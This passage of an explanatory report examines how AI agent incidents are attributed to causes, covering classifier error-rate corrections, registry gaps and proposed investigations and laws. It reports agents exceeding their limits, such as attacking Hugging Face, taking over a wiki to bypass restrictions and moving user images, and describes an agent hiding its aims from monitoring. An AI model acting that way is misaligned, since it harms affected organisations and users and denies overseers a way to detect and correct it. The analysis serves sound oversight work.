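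The total is more useful than any single flag. If *s* is the true share of incidents that stem from an agent's own aims, the share that the classifier flags is

0.90*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*).

In the example that share is 670 out of 10,000, or 0.067. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02,

which is the correct 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A regulator could learn in this way that about 200 of the incidents came from agents' own aims without knowing which 200, and that might be enough to decide whether the problem is growing.

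### When the error rates change

The correction works only if the investigators know both error rates and the rates stay the same. In the next table, the true share stays at 2% and the classifier's performance changes, but the investigators still assume 90% and 5%.

| What has changed | Incidents flagged | Share they would calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 670 | 2.0% |
| Wrong flags rise from 5% to 6% | 768 | 3.2% |
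| Wrong flags fall from 5% to 3% | 474 | Below zero |
| The classifier catches 45%, not 90% | 580 | 0.9% |

If the rate of wrong flags rises by one percentage point, harm caused by agents' own aims appears more than 50% more common. The estimate is this sensitive because such harm is rare compared with the errors.

People and agents can change these rates on purpose. An attacker who knows how the classifier works could word a planted order to resemble the agent's own reasoning, which would increase wrong flags and shift blame to the developer. An operator who wants to blame a "rogue agent" could edit a transcript with the same effect. An agent with a hidden aim would have reason to avoid writing anything that revealed it, which would lower the catch rate.

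New models change the rates unintentionally. A new model may reason in different words, or its developer may switch from releasing its full reasoning to releasing summaries. Motives can also differ between models, as the research on cheating found, so a classifier tuned on last year's transcripts may misclassify this year's.

The mix of other causes also matters. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 15% of incidents where an agent used unapproved means, because these look most like an agent pursuing its own aims, and 2.5% of incidents with other causes. If unapproved means account for a fifth of the incidents not caused by agents' own aims, the overall false-positive rate is 5%. If that share grows to two fifths, the rate rises to 7.5%, although neither the classifier nor the models have changed. Investigators who still assumed a 5% rate would calculate that agents' own aims caused 4.9% of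 incidents, when they actually caused 2%.

To measure these rates, investigators need incidents whose causes they already know. Estimating a 5% rate of wrong flags to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take about 7,300 incidents known to have causes other than the agent's own aims. Measuring the catch rate would take confirmed cases of agents pursuing their own aims, which are scarce. Investigators could train models to have such aims and test the classifier on them, but artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

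Careful investigation of a sample would be a safer check, because the answer would not depend on the classifier behaving as it did last year. In the invented example, the investigators could look closely at all 670 flagged incidents and at 500 of the unflagged ones, picked at random. At $300 each, the computing for these 1,170 cases would cost about $350,000, less than it cost in the Hugging Face inquiry. At one working day per case, the human work would take one investigator about five years. The random sample would contain, on average, only one of the 20 cases that the classifier missed. If it contained three, the investigators would estimate 56 missed cases, and if it contained none, they would estimate zero.

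### What public registries leave out

These calculations assume that the 10,000 incidents are a complete set or a fair sample. A registry compiled from news reports and company statements is neither. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had publicly reported only 27 cases. The figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which presents them as an admission in the headline but as the state's allegation in the article. If they are right, a registry built on public reports would have missed about two thirds of one company's cases.

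The missing cases are unlikely to resemble the reported ones. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems and announced it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the agents' activity on the German wiki only after outside researchers found them there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company promised rules for reporting such behaviour and published them on 16 September. Abdullahi points out in *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* that, without clearer standards, companies have a lot of freedom to decide which behaviour the public hears about.

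Incidents also become public in different ways depending on their cause. A vendor that catches spies using its model has reason to announce it. Mishaps with vague instructions or missing limits mostly reach the news when the user is well known or posts about them, as Lemkin and Yue did, and a firm whose analyst wiped a database would rather keep quiet. The proportions of causes in a registry therefore depend heavily on who chose to disclose incidents.

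A count of the outsiders affected by AI agents can quickly go out of date, as OpenAI's did. In July, OpenAI wrote in an update to its first notice that credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face had been compromised, and that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike were helping it check the effect on third parties. By September it had notified "dozens" of organisations that its agents might have affected them. By 26 September the number had passed 100, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected this to take months.

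A notice does not prove harm, however. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article that draws on the BBC, quotes OpenAI as saying that some recipients might decide that the information was meant to be public or that nothing worrying had happened, while others might find a security flaw to repair. The recipients included the US Census Bureau, where agents had used tools meant for software developers to get public data. Several organisations asked OpenAI not to name them, so an outside registry could not follow up those cases.

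OpenAI's categories for the behaviour also don't show whether an agent misunderstood its task, took a shortcut or picked up a habit in training. The company calls some cases misalignment and others "agent spam", which covers unexpected activity such as posting information online. In at least 53 incidents, an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but the company accepts that this did not justify what the agents did.

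A registry also needs a rule for what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 700 (one per participating agent), or as about 17,600 (one per action). In a registry of 10,000 entries that counted agents, this attack would make up 7% of the entries and could determine which cause seemed most common.

Registries are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur and noticing repeated patterns, such as the same text appearing on several sites, but they are a poor basis for estimating what percentage of harms come from malicious users, bad instructions or agents' own aims.

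### Deep inquiries into a few cases

METR proposed a more selective approach in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the plan. Companies would log all incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. In a report that May, METR had used non-public information from major developers to document 44 incidents at those companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

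In a full inquiry, investigators would establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in training, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests retraining a model without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and proposes shorter initial inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

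The August inquiry, whose terms left out training, was much closer to the short version.

Investigating the most serious incidents makes sense for preventing disasters, but it can't show how common each cause is, because minor incidents may have different causes. If companies also had outsiders investigate a few incidents picked at random from the same log, the results would provide the known answers that a classifier needs. They might also reveal incidents that a company had wrongly logged as minor.

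In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work with its internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may get access to training data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the reward-based training that the company blames for its agents' cheating. This work could answer the question about training that the August inquiry left open, at least for newer models.

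OpenAI still controls much of Apollo's access. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security or intellectual property. Evaluators might therefore be unable to trace a suspicious habit back to an earlier training run that nobody had thought to include in the agreement.

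### Investigators with legal powers

A public body might be better placed to insist. On 18 November 2026 two US House members, one from each party, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would review significant incidents affecting American organisations, identify root causes and recommend improvements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. It would have no power to regulate or punish, its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, and a majority of members would have to approve each investigation.

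Keeping liability out of the reviews should make engineers more willing to say what went wrong. It would also let a board report that three causes contributed without dividing the damages among them, which fits what the evidence can show. But a company worried about lawsuits may still withhold information if others can use the board's findings in court. The bill would set rules on access to information, and the board's usefulness depends largely on whether those rules let it demand complete transcripts and run the models itself.

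California's experience suggests that ordering a company to provide information is not always enough. Infobae reports that Bonta ordered OpenAI to do so on 30 September. According to the lawsuit, the company replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not hand over the documents he wanted. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed in November that her office had opened a criminal investigation into whether AI agents had broken into banks, and it has been collecting access logs from the banks themselves, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). Those logs should help to show what the agents did and where they connected from, but the agents' instructions and reasoning would still be with the companies that ran them.

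Other bills would require companies to report incidents without being asked. In June 2026 a House Republican proposed that developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Capitol Releases describes what may be the same bill. In that description, the Department of Commerce would choose which models are covered, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in July, would require reporting and let the government order a model's shutdown.

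In the Medicare case, a seven-day reporting deadline would have required a report about three weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, if the law covered the model and counted the break-in as dangerous activity. It would not have shortened the weeks before anyone documented the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly finds fewer incidents to report, so a low count could mean safe agents or poor monitoring.

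A report written within a week will also often give the wrong cause. The accepted explanation of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, changed between July and late August. A register of these early reports would need to mark each cause as provisional and let investigators correct it later.
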